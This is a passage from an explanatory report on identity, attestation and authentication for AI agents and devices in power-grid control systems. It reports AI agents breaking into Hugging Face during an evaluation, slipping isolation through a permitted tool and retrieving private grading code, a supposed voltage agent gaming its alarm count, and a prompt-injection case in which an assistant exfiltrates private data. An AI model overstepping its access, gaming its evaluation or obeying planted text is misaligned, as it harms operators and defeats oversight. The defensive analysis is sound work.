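In both Ukrainian attacks, people restored power by operating the equipment themselves. In Poland, the heat plant recovered because its staff were on site and had saved copies of the controllers' programs. None of these recoveries depended on an admission check, and the same methods would have worked about as well if a check had caused the outage by refusing a legitimate command.

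The IT Nerd (2026), in *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*, quotes a survey by the training organization SANS in which only 15 percent of respondents said their organizations could fully sustain manual operation beyond 48 hours. The Ukrainian companies managed for months with limited remote control, partly because their networks were old enough that staff were used to switching by hand. A utility that hands routine switching to an agent gives its staff less practice at it, so they may be less able to take over if the gateway fails closed.

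### AI agents in Booz Allen's laboratory

In October 2026, Booz Allen, a consulting firm and large US government contractor, released the results of a test in which AI agents attacked industrial control systems in an isolated laboratory. Townsend (2026) reports in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* that the agents met every objective in all eight scenarios. They did not know the systems beforehand and needed just over 16 minutes to get from a compromised perimeter to the industrial control network. They changed their approach when blocked, and they moved physical equipment within minutes.

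Daws (2026), in *Booz Allen tests reveal AI breached industrial controls in 16 minutes*, includes the movement of equipment in the 16 minutes. Townsend's narrower version is safer to rely on. The 16 minutes also start when the perimeter is compromised, so the figure does not measure how long a utility's outer defences would hold.

Eight successes out of eight is a strong result, but the sample is small. Even if Booz Allen had drawn the scenarios at random from real plants, the result would be consistent with a true success rate as low as about 69 percent. The scenarios were not a random sample, and a real utility differs from a laboratory in ways that could help either the attacker or the defender. Its network has grown over decades and contains undocumented equipment that may confuse an intruder or offer a way in. Its operators may notice a strange reading and telephone a substation. An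 agent can often try again after a mistake in a laboratory, but a mistake on a live grid may trip a relay and alert the operators. Booz Allen also sells cybersecurity services, so it has a commercial interest in alarming results.

The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, built a tool called ALOHA that uses Anthropic's model Claude to re-enact known attacks so that defenders can study them. PNNL (2026) reports that ALOHA needed three hours for an attack of more than 100 steps, and estimates that the same job would typically take weeks. Anthropic describes the target as a working model of a water treatment plant, which the laboratory operates for the US cybersecurity agency CISA. The researchers had given Claude ready-made tools for acting on computer networks, so the speed was partly due to their preparation.

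CERT Polska found that the damage at the Polish wind farms was at least partly automated, and that the automation worked through the devices on a network in order and stopped if it failed at one. A single device with a changed password could therefore protect the ones after it. Booz Allen's agents looked for another way when something blocked them. Against an intruder like that, blocking one attempt helps an operator much less, and a forgotten permission elsewhere on the list becomes more dangerous.

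Faster attacks also make refusing access more valuable relative to detecting intruders. In Poland the intruders explored the smaller heat plant for a week before they acted, and there were signs of intrusion at the large one for months, so a well-staffed security team had time to notice. The same team would have very little time against an agent that reaches the control network in 15 minutes, and comparing software with its baseline once a month would be far too slow. A default-deny rule works equally fast against a person or an agent, provided that it covers the route the attacker finds.

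Known attacks on real control systems have so far used AI in a more limited way. In August 2026, US agencies warned that hackers were using AI-generated scripts against a widely used family of Siemens industrial controllers. Starks (2026), in *AI-fueled attacks pose ‘active threat’ to water, other sectors, U.S. agencies warn*, describes this as possibly a first. In that case a model wrote code and people decided how to use it. CERT Polska suspects that AI also wrote code for one erasing program that the intruders used against a manufacturing company in December 2025. One function had comments that a human programmer would be unlikely to write, and its method of overwriting files looked fast but was slower than overwriting them completely.

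Models have improved a lot since that program was written, so its clumsiness doesn't show what an attacker could produce now. But the checks would treat AI-written code like any other code. A software allowlist, for example, would block any program that hasn't been approved.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Booz Allen instructed its agents to attack. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were also in a cybersecurity evaluation, but Hugging Face was not part of the test and the agents had no permission to enter its systems.

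Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) attributes the incident to an AI model that found new vulnerabilities on its own. The independent evaluator METR investigated and gave a fuller account in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026). It found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored, rather than to steal the answers. In a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026), OpenAI also said that on 19 July five agents ran commands on its own research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code.

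Unlike the attackers in Ukraine and Poland, these agents did not use stolen access, which is the important difference for a grid operator. OpenAI had started them and given them their task, so an attested identity would have correctly confirmed that they were the right software in the right place. It could not have shown that they would go beyond the task. A connection rule isolated the test network, and the agents got around it partly by communicating through a permitted software-fetching tool.

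The agents at OpenAI were being tested on hacking, while a utility's dispatch agent would have a different task and, ideally, fewer tools. The incident therefore can't be used to estimate how often a utility's own agent would overstep, but it shows how an agent can treat the system that judges it as something to investigate or change. A utility might judge its voltage-control agent by the number of voltage alarms each day. The agent could reduce that number by switching in the right reactors or by raising the threshold at which an alarm sounds. If its credential allows it to change alarm settings, an identity check will admit both requests. The operator has to withhold that permission in advance or have the gateway refuse the change.

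## How software proves what it is: SPIFFE and remote attestation

Software receives an attested identity only after a separate computer examines evidence of what the software is and where it runs. The passwords that intruders used in Ukraine and Poland required no such check. Engineers developed attestation mostly for ordinary programs in cloud data centres. It only partly suits AI agents, because the evidence covers an agent's files but not the text it reads while working.

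### Attester, verifier and relying party

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023) supplies the usual vocabulary for remote attestation. It was published as RFC 9334 by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet. RFC 9334 defines three main roles. The attester is the machine that has to prove its state, the verifier examines the proof, and the relying party uses the verifier's conclusion to decide what to allow. The document describes an architecture rather than a protocol, so two products can both follow it and still not work together.

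One of its examples is the power grid, where equipment should accept commands only from a requester that nobody has compromised. When an agent asks to open a breaker, the server running the agent is the attester and the gateway is the relying party. The verifier is a third computer, which the utility would normally run.

The attester sends signed measurements. Most are hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from a file. Changing even one character of the file produces a completely different hash. The verifier compares each hash with a reference value, which is the hash of an approved version of the file.

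A tampered program could report the hash of the genuine one, so something else has to measure it. In RFC 9334's example, code in read-only memory measures the program that starts the operating system before running that program. The program then measures the core of the operating system, which can measure the application. No layer can alter the record of its own measurement. A security chip called a Trusted Platform Module (TPM) often stores and signs these records. But the TPM relies on other components for the measurements, so corrupt measuring code at the start of this chain would get a valid signature on false values. The verifier also has to trust the manufacturer's assurance that the chip protects its keys.

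The gateway applies its own policy to the verifier's result, and it can limit an agent's access as well as admit or refuse it. RFC 9334 suggests giving reduced access to a system that cannot prove a good state. If the agent's software is one version behind, the gateway could let it keep reading measurements but stop it from opening breakers. If a mistake in the reference values made a sound agent fail verification, the utility would then lose only some of the agent's functions.

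### Passport or background check

RFC 9334 describes two routes for the messages. In the passport model, the agent's server sends its evidence to the verifier, gets back a signed result, and shows that result to each gateway it contacts. In the background-check model, the server sends its evidence to the gateway, which forwards it to the verifier and waits for an answer. The gateway doesn't need to understand the evidence, which helps if it has little memory.

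If the verifier is down, an agent with a passport can keep using it until it expires, but under the background-check model the next request that needs a check fails. A utility might want the background check for rare and drastic actions, such as disconnecting a town, because it uses newer evidence. However, a false denial can do the most damage for these same actions, and the utility may need them on a day when much of its network is down.

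The verifier must also check that evidence is fresh, or an intruder could record good evidence on Monday and replay it from an infected machine on Tuesday. One defence is a nonce, a random number that the verifier sends and the attester must sign along with its measurements. Monday's recording would contain the wrong number. A nonce requires an extra exchange of messages. Timestamps avoid that but need synchronized clocks, so a drifting clock in a substation could make good evidence look stale. RFC 9334 also describes epoch IDs, markers that a trusted server sends out at intervals and that attesters include in their evidence.

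Even fresh evidence shows only the program's state when it was measured. If an intruder alters the program in memory a second later, the credential remains valid until it expires, which is one reason to keep its lifetime short.

### How SPIRE issues a credential

SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, is a set of open standards for giving programs names and credentials. SPIRE is free software that implements these standards. A SPIRE server issues the credentials, and a helper program on each machine passes them to the programs running there. The project calls this helper an "agent", but it follows fixed rules and is not an autonomous agent.

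Suppose a utility wants to admit a voltage-control agent. An engineer first creates a registration entry on the SPIRE server. The entry lists the agent's name, the machine it may run on, and the properties its process must have, which SPIRE calls selectors. The server issues no identity to a process that matches no entry, so SPIRE denies by default.

The helper then has to prove which machine it is running on. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Server Configuration Reference* lists nine built-in methods. On a rented cloud machine, the helper can present a document signed by the cloud provider. In a control centre, it can use a TPM that holds a certificate for that device. The weakest method is a join token, a one-time code that an administrator generates on the server and enters on the new machine, by default within ten minutes. It is evidence that somebody had the code, but not of what the hardware is. Even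 the TPM method mainly identifies the machine. A utility that also wants the chain of start-up measurements from RFC 9334 would have to add it.

The next step is to identify the process. The voltage agent contacts the helper through a local connection, without a password. The helper queries the operating system to find out which process is calling, then turns that process's properties into selectors, as SPIFFE's *SPIRE Agent Configuration Reference* describes. These might include the user account, the hash of the program file or the container image (a package holding a program and the libraries it needs). If the engineer specified only the user account, any program running under that account would receive the voltage agent's identity, including an intruder's script. If the engineer specified the hash, a changed program would be refused, but so would a legitimate update until somebody corrected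 the entry.

If the selectors match, the helper creates a new secret key and the server signs a certificate that links the key to the agent's name. When the agent connects to the gateway, each side presents its certificate, proves that it holds the matching secret key, and checks that an authority it trusts signed the other side's certificate. The agent needs this check too, because a false gateway could send it false readings. The gateway then uses the agent's name to look up what the agent is allowed to do.

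A SPIRE certificate gives the gateway a name and a signature but none of the measurements behind them. The gateway normally cannot determine whether the machine was attested with a TPM or a join token, so the utility has to enforce its attestation requirements on the SPIRE server.

### If the issuer goes down

By default, a SPIRE certificate lasts one hour, and the authority that signs it lasts 24 hours before SPIRE replaces it. SPIRE can also issue a signed token, which suits connections where a certificate cannot reach the service. Anyone who copies the token can use it until it expires after five minutes.

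If the SPIRE server fails, the agent can keep opening new connections until its certificate expires, which takes almost 60 minutes if the agent has just renewed it but only seconds if it was about to expire. With tokens, the agent has between a few seconds and almost five minutes.

The second case should be rare with certificates, because SPIRE normally renews them about halfway through their life. A failure just before a scheduled renewal leaves the agent with about 30 minutes before its certificate expires. If failures are equally likely at any time, the agent has 45 minutes on average. The certificate gets within seconds of expiring only if renewals have already been failing for half an hour, which is a good reason to raise an alarm at the first failed renewal.

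These times apply to new connections. An ordinary encrypted connection doesn't close when a certificate expires, so an already connected agent may carry on for hours unless the gateway disconnects it. That could keep voltage control running through an outage, but it could also keep a compromised agent connected. If the machine reboots while the server is down, the agent loses whatever time it had left, because SPIRE's helper normally keeps the agent's certificates only in memory.

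Grid emergencies can last much longer than an hour; the 2015 outages in Ukraine lasted up to six. If a similar outage also cut off the SPIRE server, an agent meant to help restore power could lose its access before the work was done.

The helper's own certificate also lasts an hour by default, so after a longer outage each helper must prove its machine's identity again. With a TPM this can happen automatically, but with join tokens an administrator has to issue a new token for every machine. The server accepts only one such attempt per second from each network address, so readmitting 300 substations that share one address would take at least five minutes.

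The utility can set a longer certificate lifetime for a particular agent. Because the agent renews its certificate halfway through, it may have only half the lifetime left when an outage starts, so it needs a 12-hour certificate to be sure of surviving a six-hour outage. The utility would probably have to lengthen the signing authority's 24-hour lifetime as well, because SPIRE shortens any certificate that would outlast its authority. But a thief who copies the key could also use it for up to 12 hours. The gateway can shorten that time by refusing the agent's name as soon as staff learn of the theft, so a short lifetime mainly protects against thefts that nobody has noticed.

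The OpenID Foundation, a non-profit that writes standards for logging in to internet services, argues in its *Response to NIST Request for Information* (2026) that most agents' tokens should expire within minutes. Its members had seen companies store agent tokens that lasted four months. The foundation also wants systems to fail closed when they cannot validate the chain of trust behind a credential, rather than silently fall back on keys saved earlier.

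This advice is sound for office software, but on a grid it can conflict with the IEC 62443-3-3 rule on essential functions. A utility that follows it therefore needs a local automatic control, or a crew who can arrive in time, as a backup for any essential task it gives the agent.

### What a utility can measure in an AI agent

For a conventional program, a hash of the code identifies nearly everything that determines what the program will do with a given input. An AI agent's behaviour also depends on several other parts, and a utility can measure most of them if it runs the agent on its own machines. One option is to run the agent in a hardware enclave, a protected area of a processor that isolates a program even from the machine's administrator. The enclave can also sign a statement of what it loaded.

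| Part of the agent | What the utility can check | What remains open after a match |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Hash of the program files | Faults in the approved code |
| Container | Hash of the whole package | Data and settings loaded after the start |
| Hardware enclave | The processor's signed statement of what it loaded | What the loaded program does with its input |
| Model weights | Hash of the file of learned numbers | How the model responds to new situations |
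| System prompt | Hash of the standing instructions | Later text that contradicts them |
| Tool list | Hash of the tools' names, descriptions and permissions | Changes in a remote service behind a tool |

SPIRE's usual selectors cover the code and the container. The utility could cover the weights and the prompt by building them into the container or by having a separate program measure them before the agent starts. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) recommends a short-lived identity tied to signatures of the agent's current code and model, with a new check at each critical operation.

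Measuring the weights for every breaker command would be too slow. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, so a computer that reads two gigabytes a second needs 70 seconds to hash it. That delay is acceptable once at start-up, but not while a line overheats. The check at each operation would have to use a stored measurement, and the weights would have to be protected from changes after they were measured. Small controllers in substations face much tighter limits and need lighter forms of attestation.

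A hash of an agent's tool list may not reveal a change in what a tool does. The OpenID Foundation describes demonstrations in which a tool with a harmless name, such as a "random fact of the day" server, behaved well at first and later changed to steal data. If the change happened on the tool's own server, the agent's copy of the name and description could stay the same, and so could the hash of that copy.

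The foundation also points out that two agents can share a model and behave very differently because their contexts, the instructions and other text given to the model, are different. Current systems have no standard way to represent an agent's context in its identity. A utility could at least register an agent that advises operators and an agent that switches lines under separate names, even if both use the same model. Otherwise an approval for the first could also cover the second.

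### What attestation cannot show

A match on every row of the table would show that the agent is the one the utility approved, but not that the utility was right to approve it. OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face would presumably have matched too. Testing is the only real evidence about how a model behaves, and it covers just a sample of situations.

A match also doesn't show whether somebody has manipulated the agent's input. Kalyanasundaram (2026) describes a demonstration from May 2025 in which researchers planted a malicious report on GitHub, a site for sharing code. An AI assistant read the report and then copied data out of the user's private projects. The researchers didn't need to alter the assistant's software. On a grid, the planted text could be in a contractor's maintenance note that the agent reads before it proposes a switching plan. A digital signature would help by showing who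 wrote the note, but a careless or dishonest contractor can sign a bad note.

Attestation covers the least when an agent's model is hosted remotely. When the utility's copy of an agent sends readings to a vendor's servers, SPIRE can attest only the program that sends them. The vendor's certificate shows that the answer came from the vendor, but not which model produced it.

In principle, the vendor could close much of this gap by running the model in an enclave and giving the utility signed evidence of the weights. The utility could then detect silent model updates that the North American change-control rules can miss. It would need a reference value from the vendor, and the vendor would have to announce every change. A match would show only that the model had not changed, so the utility would still need to test whether it switches lines well. In RFC 9334's machine-learning example, the manufacturer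 checks evidence from the customer's device before releasing a model to it, to keep the customer from copying the model. Here, the vendor would instead have to provide evidence to the utility.

The agent's own identity doesn't reach the vendor either. According to the OpenID Foundation, direct access to most language models, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's, still required an API key in March 2026. An API key is a fixed secret that works for anyone who has it. A utility could keep the key on a separate gateway, hidden from the agent, because text planted in the agent's input might cause it to reveal any key it held.

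### NIST's work on agent identity

The main US effort to turn these methods into guidance for agents comes from the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), a part of NIST. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026) proposed a project and invited comments on questions including whether an agent's identity should be fixed or change with its task, and whether to tie it to hardware or software. Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*, a law firm's summary, lists SPIFFE and SPIRE among the standards under consideration. According to the summary, the project would not cover external agents from untrusted sources, so for now it would help a utility more with its own agents than with outside ones.

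The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to the programme note for *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a talk at an industry conference in November. The OpenID Foundation responded to a separate NIST request about the security of AI agents, and called for agents to have their own identities instead of borrowed ones, which it described as its most important recommendation. The Foundation's members had seen insurance companies whose AI agents decided claims while logged in as human adjusters, so the records attributed the agents' decisions to those people.

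NIST's *Back to the Future*, a 27 August 2026 post that draws on the comments, treats agent security mostly as an old problem. People share their own passwords with agents, leave long-lived keys in configuration files and grant far more access than the job requires. Its recommended remedies include SPIFFE and OAuth 2.0, a standard that lets a user authorize a program without giving it a password. The post warns that agents with broad access can take unexpected routes to a goal, and that even tightly limited agents may find forgotten credentials and use them to gain more access.

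It is also sceptical of asking a person to approve everything. Users who get too many requests start clicking "allow" without reading them, so their approvals no longer show that anybody took responsibility.

Booth (2026) continued the series on 27 October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, which, according to the August post, would cover principles for a durable design. The NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, uses "SI", for "super intelligence", where the concept paper used "AI". The NCCoE has published a summary of the comments and is still accepting more, but it has not yet drafted a project description. A utility that wants attested identities for its agents in 2026 can therefore build on general standards such as SPIFFE, but it has no finished NIST guideline for agents and nothing from this project written for control rooms.

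US agencies are in a similar position with their own agents. According to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026), Doug Cossa, a federal intelligence official, said in August that the government had no unified system across agencies for establishing an agent's identity.

### Its own identity or a person's authority

Almost everyone in this debate agrees that an agent shouldn't log in with a person's password. They disagree about what should replace it, particularly whether the chain of authority must always start with a human.

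Kalyanasundaram argues that agents should be "first-class identity principals", meaning that access systems should treat an agent as an actor in its own right, as they treat an employee. SpruceID, a company that sells digital identity software, made a similar argument in its comment to NIST. In its design, the agent keeps a lasting identity and receives short-lived credentials for particular actions. The company asked NIST to test this approach against OAuth's on security, scalability and running costs.

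The Foundation for American Innovation's *Human-Anchored Intent-Bound Delegation for AI Agents* would tie every agent to a real, unique person without revealing who that person is. The agent could keep the same name across tasks, but its authority would last for only one task. The link to a person would make it harder to create thousands of agents that nobody is accountable for. That danger is much greater on the open internet than inside a utility, which should already know which agents it has installed.

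NIST and the OpenID Foundation want agents to have both kinds of identity. In NIST's version, the agent has its own identifier and credentials, bound to the identity of the user or system that operates it. The OpenID Foundation would link the agent's credentials to its software and to the person or organization it acts for, and record that link in every log entry. Neither requires the agent to be linked to a human. Microsoft also combines the two kinds of identity for agents in its cloud network.

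On a grid, tying an agent's authority strictly to an individual causes problems when the agent works around the clock. Suppose the voltage agent acts on the authority of the engineer who installed it. When she leaves the company, CIP-004 requires the utility to remove her remote access within 24 hours, and the agent could lose its authority too. The utility could transfer that authority to the dispatcher on duty, but someone would have to renew it at every shift change, and the gateway would treat the agent as unauthorized if they forgot. It would be safer to attach the standing authority to a job position or to the utility itself, with a named person responsible for reviewing it.

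Delegation is more useful when a person starts a particular job. If a dispatcher asks an agent to prepare and carry out a switching plan for one line, the gateway can require that both the agent and the dispatcher have permission for each step. An agent allowed to operate 40 breakers would then be limited to the few the job needs. Unlike a shared login, this would also let the log record separately who gave the order and which software carried it out.

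Infosys' *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture* points out that an agent may act for several people within one task and pass parts of it to other agents. Two dispatchers might ask the same agent to relieve two overloads, and the best plan might open a breaker that only one of them is authorized to operate. If the gateway combines their permissions, each dispatcher gains powers through the agent that he doesn't have himself. If it allows only what both may do, it could refuse the one step that would relieve the line. Keeping the jobs separate avoids giving either dispatcher extra powers, but the agent then has to ask the authorized dispatcher before it opens the breaker.

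The agent needs its own identity even when it uses a dispatcher's authority, because attestation applies to software. The dispatcher's authority cannot show whether the program using it is the approved version or a tampered copy.

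## Checks against real-time deadlines: substation messages and device self-measurement

A gateway can usually spend a second checking a switching plan without causing harm, but a relay that has detected a short circuit can't wait that long for its breaker to open. Relays in modern substations have about three milliseconds to deliver a trip command, including any proof of who sent it. Simple industrial controllers may have to stop controlling while they measure their own memory for attestation. The published measurements come from ordinary devices with fixed programs, so they show how long a check can take but not how AI agents behave.

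### Trip commands over Ethernet

In an older substation, a relay trips a breaker over a dedicated copper wire. In a digital one, it sends a GOOSE (Generic Object Oriented Substation Event) message over the local Ethernet network, using a format from the IEC 61850 standard for substation communication. Every device subscribed to the relay's messages receives them, including the one that operates the breaker.

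GOOSE saves time by omitting acknowledgements. After an event, the relay repeats its message in quick succession and then at growing intervals, so if a copy is lost, the receiver waits only briefly for the next one. Each message contains a state number, which goes up by one when something changes, and a sequence number, which counts the repeats.

The deadline depends on the type of message. *Protecting Time aware Real Time Traffic in the Smart Grid*, a technical presentation, lists 3 milliseconds (ms) for trips, 100 ms for slow automatic functions and 500 ms for operators' commands. The 3 ms limit has to cover the software at both ends, any cryptography and the network between them. The breaker then takes another few tens of milliseconds to open.

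*Anomaly Detection in IEC-61850 GOOSE Networks* (2026) gives a slightly looser limit of 4 ms. It points out that any device on the same network segment can replay or fabricate GOOSE messages. Basic GOOSE messages carry no proof of origin. The North American default-deny rule helps little here because it applies at the edge of the network and its new version exempts time-sensitive protection messages.

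### From signatures to shared keys

In 2007, the first edition of IEC 62351-6, the security standard for these messages, recommended a digital signature on each message. The relay would sign with a secret key, and any subscriber could verify the signature with the matching public key. To sign with RSA, the chosen method, the relay raises a number derived from the message to a very large secret power and keeps the remainder after dividing by another very large number. This typically takes over a thousand multiplications of numbers more than a hundred digits long.

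In *Authentication of GOOSE Messages under Timing Constraints in IEC 61850 Substations*, Elbez, Keller and Hagenmeyer timed RSA on a laptop and collected earlier measurements from other machines. They compared RSA with HMAC, which does not need RSA's arithmetic.

| Hardware | RSA signature, 1,024-bit key | HMAC |
|---|---|---|
| Raspberry Pi 2, a small single-board computer | 10–12 ms | 0.053 ms |
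| BeagleBone Black, another single-board computer | 5–7 ms | 0.023 ms |
| Laptop with an Intel i7-8550U processor | 4.3 ms | 0.016 ms |
| Server with an Intel Xeon X3440 processor | 0.3 ms | 0.004 ms |

Of these machines, only the server could sign within 3 ms, and substation relays don't use hardware like that. Longer keys, which NIST has recommended since 2013, would make signing even slower.

HMAC is a message authentication code (MAC), a short tag that the sender computes from the message and a secret key. The sender hashes the key together with the message, then hashes the result with the key again. The receiver, which has the same key, repeats the calculation and discards the message if the two tags differ. On the hardware in the table, HMAC was about 75 to 300 times faster than RSA.

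The current edition of the standard (IEC, 2020) relies on such codes. It also advises against encrypting messages with a 3 ms deadline, so an intruder on the network can still read them.

*Analysis of Message Authentication Solutions for IEC 61850 in Substation Automation Systems* lists what the standard lost with this change, including easy key distribution and proof of origin that an outsider can verify. A trip command goes to several devices, so they all need the key, and any of them can produce a valid code in another's name. After a false trip, an investigator could not tell from the code whether the relay or a hijacked measuring device had sent the command. An agent that held the group key could impersonate every relay in the group, which is a good reason never to give an agent that key.

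Devices can still use public-key cryptography before the deadline starts. *A Lightweight and Post-Quantum Secure Framework for IEC 61869-9 Sampled Value Communication* (Hussain, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) describes how a key server first authenticates each device, typically by its certificate, and then sends it the group key. A utility could add attestation at this step, so that only devices with approved software receive the key. The attestation could take several seconds without delaying any trip.

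If the key server goes down, devices following the IEC standard fail open. A device that cannot get a new key before the old one expires raises an alarm and keeps accepting messages under the expired key. A device that has never received a key accepts unencrypted messages without verifying the code. SPIRE fails closed, so an agent whose certificate expires cannot open new connections. The IEC's choice is sensible for trip commands, since a relay that ignored a real trip could let a fault destroy a transformer. But an intruder who has stolen a group key can keep using it by keeping the key server offline, so staff have to treat the alarm as urgent.

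### A latency budget for one trip command

*Evaluation of Real-Time Mitigation Techniques for Cyber Security in IEC 61850* (Herath, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured verification times in a laboratory substation. The receiver was a program on a computer with a modest processor and 4 GB of memory. Checking the code with AES-GMAC, the standard's other recommended method, took 0.38 ms on average and 0.64 ms at most. Adding a check for replayed messages raised the average to 0.54 ms and the maximum to 0.88 ms.

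A cautious budget for one trip command uses the slowest figures:

- **Deadline:** 3.00 ms.
- **Signing (computing the code):** 0.05 ms, the HMAC time on the Raspberry Pi 2.
- **Network and message handling:** 0.95 ms. Herath and colleagues cite earlier work in which signing and delivery together took well under 1 ms, so this is the rest of a 1 ms allowance.
- **Verification and replay check:** 0.88 ms.
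- **Margin:** 3.00 − 0.05 − 0.95 − 0.88 = 1.12 ms.

These figures come from different machines, and delays in a busy substation could exceed the maximum measured in a laboratory. Still, more than a third of the allowed time is left over. An RSA signature that takes 4.3 ms would exceed the time limit by itself.

The 1.12 ms margin is too short for an outside check on each trip. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so a request and reply would use up the whole margin if the policy server were more than about 110 kilometres away, even if it answered instantly. That rules out most cloud services. A language model also usually takes longer than 1.12 ms to produce a single word.

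Newer hardware has weakened the original objection to signatures. *AMORT-V1* (Das, Agendia and colleagues, 2026) measured a median of 0.255 ms on a Raspberry Pi 5 for ML-DSA, a signature method designed to resist quantum computers, though one signature in a hundred took 0.86 ms or more. These times would fit the budget, but a GOOSE message has to fit in one Ethernet frame. A standard frame carries only 1,500 bytes, and the signature alone is about 3,300 bytes long.

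Another approach is to compute the proofs for likely messages in advance, so the sender only has to look up the right one. *Caching-based Multicast Message Authentication in Time-critical Industrial Control Systems* (2023) proposes this for GOOSE messages, which are easy to predict because the counters rise by one and a breaker is either open or closed. Dedicated chips also help. PAC World's *New architecture for GOOSE and SMV messages* reports a vendor's figure of under 7 microseconds for encrypting and authenticating a message. *Cyber sentinels harnessing deep packet inspection for real time defense of substation* presents a 2026 design that inspects the contents of substation messages and enforces security rules with a delay of microseconds. A default-deny rule can therefore be fast enough for protection traffic if it is fixed and simple and runs close to the equipment.

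The measurements that relays depend on have an even tighter schedule. At a common setting, a sensor unit sends 4,000 messages a second, or one every 0.25 ms. Hussain and colleagues built a sender on a Raspberry Pi that took 0.072 ms to build and send each of the smallest messages, including computing a lightweight authentication code called Chaskey-12. It kept up with seven of the eight standard formats. The eighth requires 96,000 messages a second, which leaves about 0.01 ms for each. A faster code would hardly help, because Chaskey-12 took less than 1 percent of the 0.072 ms.

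### Attacks that a valid code does not stop

Herath and colleagues also attacked their laboratory substation in four ways. By itself, the code stopped forged trip commands and a flood of 1,000 false messages a second. It did not stop a replay, because a recorded trip command still has a valid code. A second check caught the replay by comparing the message's state and sequence numbers with those of the previous message.

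On its own, the second check lost track of the correct numbers during the flood and began to discard genuine messages, which let the attacker cause false denials. With both checks in place, the code removed the flood before it reached the counters. But at 0.38 ms per message, this receiver could verify only about 2,600 messages a second one at a time, so a larger flood would presumably delay genuine trips.

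None of the methods helped when the attacker dropped messages inside a network switch. The counters showed the gap only after the trip command had failed to arrive. The usual remedy is a second network path. Authentication can't replace a missing message, which is another reason to let a relay trip its own breaker without depending on the network.

### The fire alarm that stops to measure itself

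A valid authentication code does not show whether somebody has altered the sender's software. Attestation can, but a simple controller often has only one processor, which may be unable to do anything else while it measures memory.

*Reconciling Remote Attestation and Safety-Critical Operation on Simple IoT Devices* (Carpent, Eldefrawy and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the danger with a fire alarm. The alarm runs on an ODROID-XU4, a small single-board computer, and reads its temperature sensor every second. A control panel occasionally requests proof that the alarm's software is intact. Measuring 100 megabytes of memory took 0.9 seconds, 1 gigabyte about 7 seconds, and the full 2 gigabytes nearly 14. If a fire breaks out just after a 1-gigabyte measurement starts, the alarm misses about seven readings before it can sound. Almost all of the measurement time is spent on hashing, so a faster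 signature would make no noticeable difference.

Malware can exploit the obvious remedy, which is to let the alarm interrupt the measurement. Malware in the second half of memory can wait until the first half has passed inspection, copy itself there during an interruption, erase the original and let the measurement continue. Every part of memory then passes, although the device was infected throughout. Other malware erases itself before the measurement reaches it and returns later.

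Carpent and colleagues compare several ways round this, each of which gives something up.

The device can lock its memory, making it read-only during the measurement so that malware cannot move. The alarm program can still run, but it may fail if it needs to write to a locked area. A less restrictive version locks everything at the start and releases each block once it has been hashed, which still catches any malware present at the start. Another version locks each block as the measurement reaches it, which leaves more memory usable early on but misses malware that erases itself before the measurement reaches it.

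The device hashes memory in small blocks in a secret random order and allows interruptions between blocks. Malware that fits in one of *n* blocks has the best chance of escaping if it jumps to a random block before each measurement. Each measurement then has a 1 in *n* chance of catching it, so it escapes a whole pass with probability (1 − 1/*n*)ⁿ, which approaches 1/*e*, or about 37 percent, when there are many blocks. Seven passes bring this probability below one in a thousand, and fourteen below one in a million (the paper gives thirteen, which is slightly too few by this formula). Malware that erases itself can still escape.

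*Remote Attestation via Self-Measurement* (Carpent, Rattanavipanon and Tsudik, 2018) presents ERASMUS, a method in which a device measures itself at set times and stores the results for a verifier to collect later. A controller could schedule its measurements for times when the process it controls can do without it. The utility learns of an infection only when it collects the results, and it misses any infection that begins and ends between two measurements. It would still need a measurement on demand when it has to know the device's state at once.

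The scheduled method looks the most practical for a substation, because maintenance periods already exist and a late warning does less damage than a controller that stops without notice.

### Newer results on industrial controllers

*SMARM+* (Laohajirapan and Rattanavipanon, 2026) tested shuffled measurement on a much smaller device, an STM32 board with a 110 MHz processor. The board ran one regular task at 10, 100 or 1,000 times a second while measuring itself. With blocks of up to 1,024 bytes, the task kept close to its normal rate. With blocks of 4,096 bytes, it ran at only about 30 percent of that rate, even when scheduled to run just 10 times a second.

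That last result is odd because a 4,096-byte block takes less than 4 ms to hash and the slowest task had 100 ms between runs. A likely explanation is that the operating system keeps time by counting interrupts, usually one every millisecond. If the device ignores interrupts for almost 4 ms, it counts one tick instead of nearly four, and its clock runs at about a quarter of its true speed. A controller with a slow clock would act late without detecting any delay, which is worse than a visible pause.

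A whole pass with the safe block size took about half a second, so seven passes would take around three and a half seconds. The board also had to keep the secret order in protected memory. The paper's improved versions reduce or eliminate that storage but make the measurement longer.

Many plants run on programmable logic controllers (PLCs), rugged computers that repeat a fixed cycle of reading sensors, running the control program and setting outputs. According to *ESBMC-PLC+* (2026), a cycle typically takes 1 to 100 ms. If a cycle takes too long, a watchdog timer puts the controller into a fault mode, as *SoK: Security of Programmable Logic Controllers* (2024) explains. A slow security check could therefore stop the process that the PLC controls.

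Das and colleagues avoided this on a Raspberry Pi 5 running OpenPLC, an open-source controller program. During 210,000 control cycles of 10 ms each, producing attestation reports never caused a missed deadline, and the slowest response took 0.317 ms. But these reports authenticated a small stored measurement. Hashing the complete software, 355 megabytes in 6,239 files, took 392 ms when the files were already in memory and 8.35 seconds, or 835 control cycles, when they were not. A report sent every second can therefore show that a controller is still responding while relying on an old measurement of its software.

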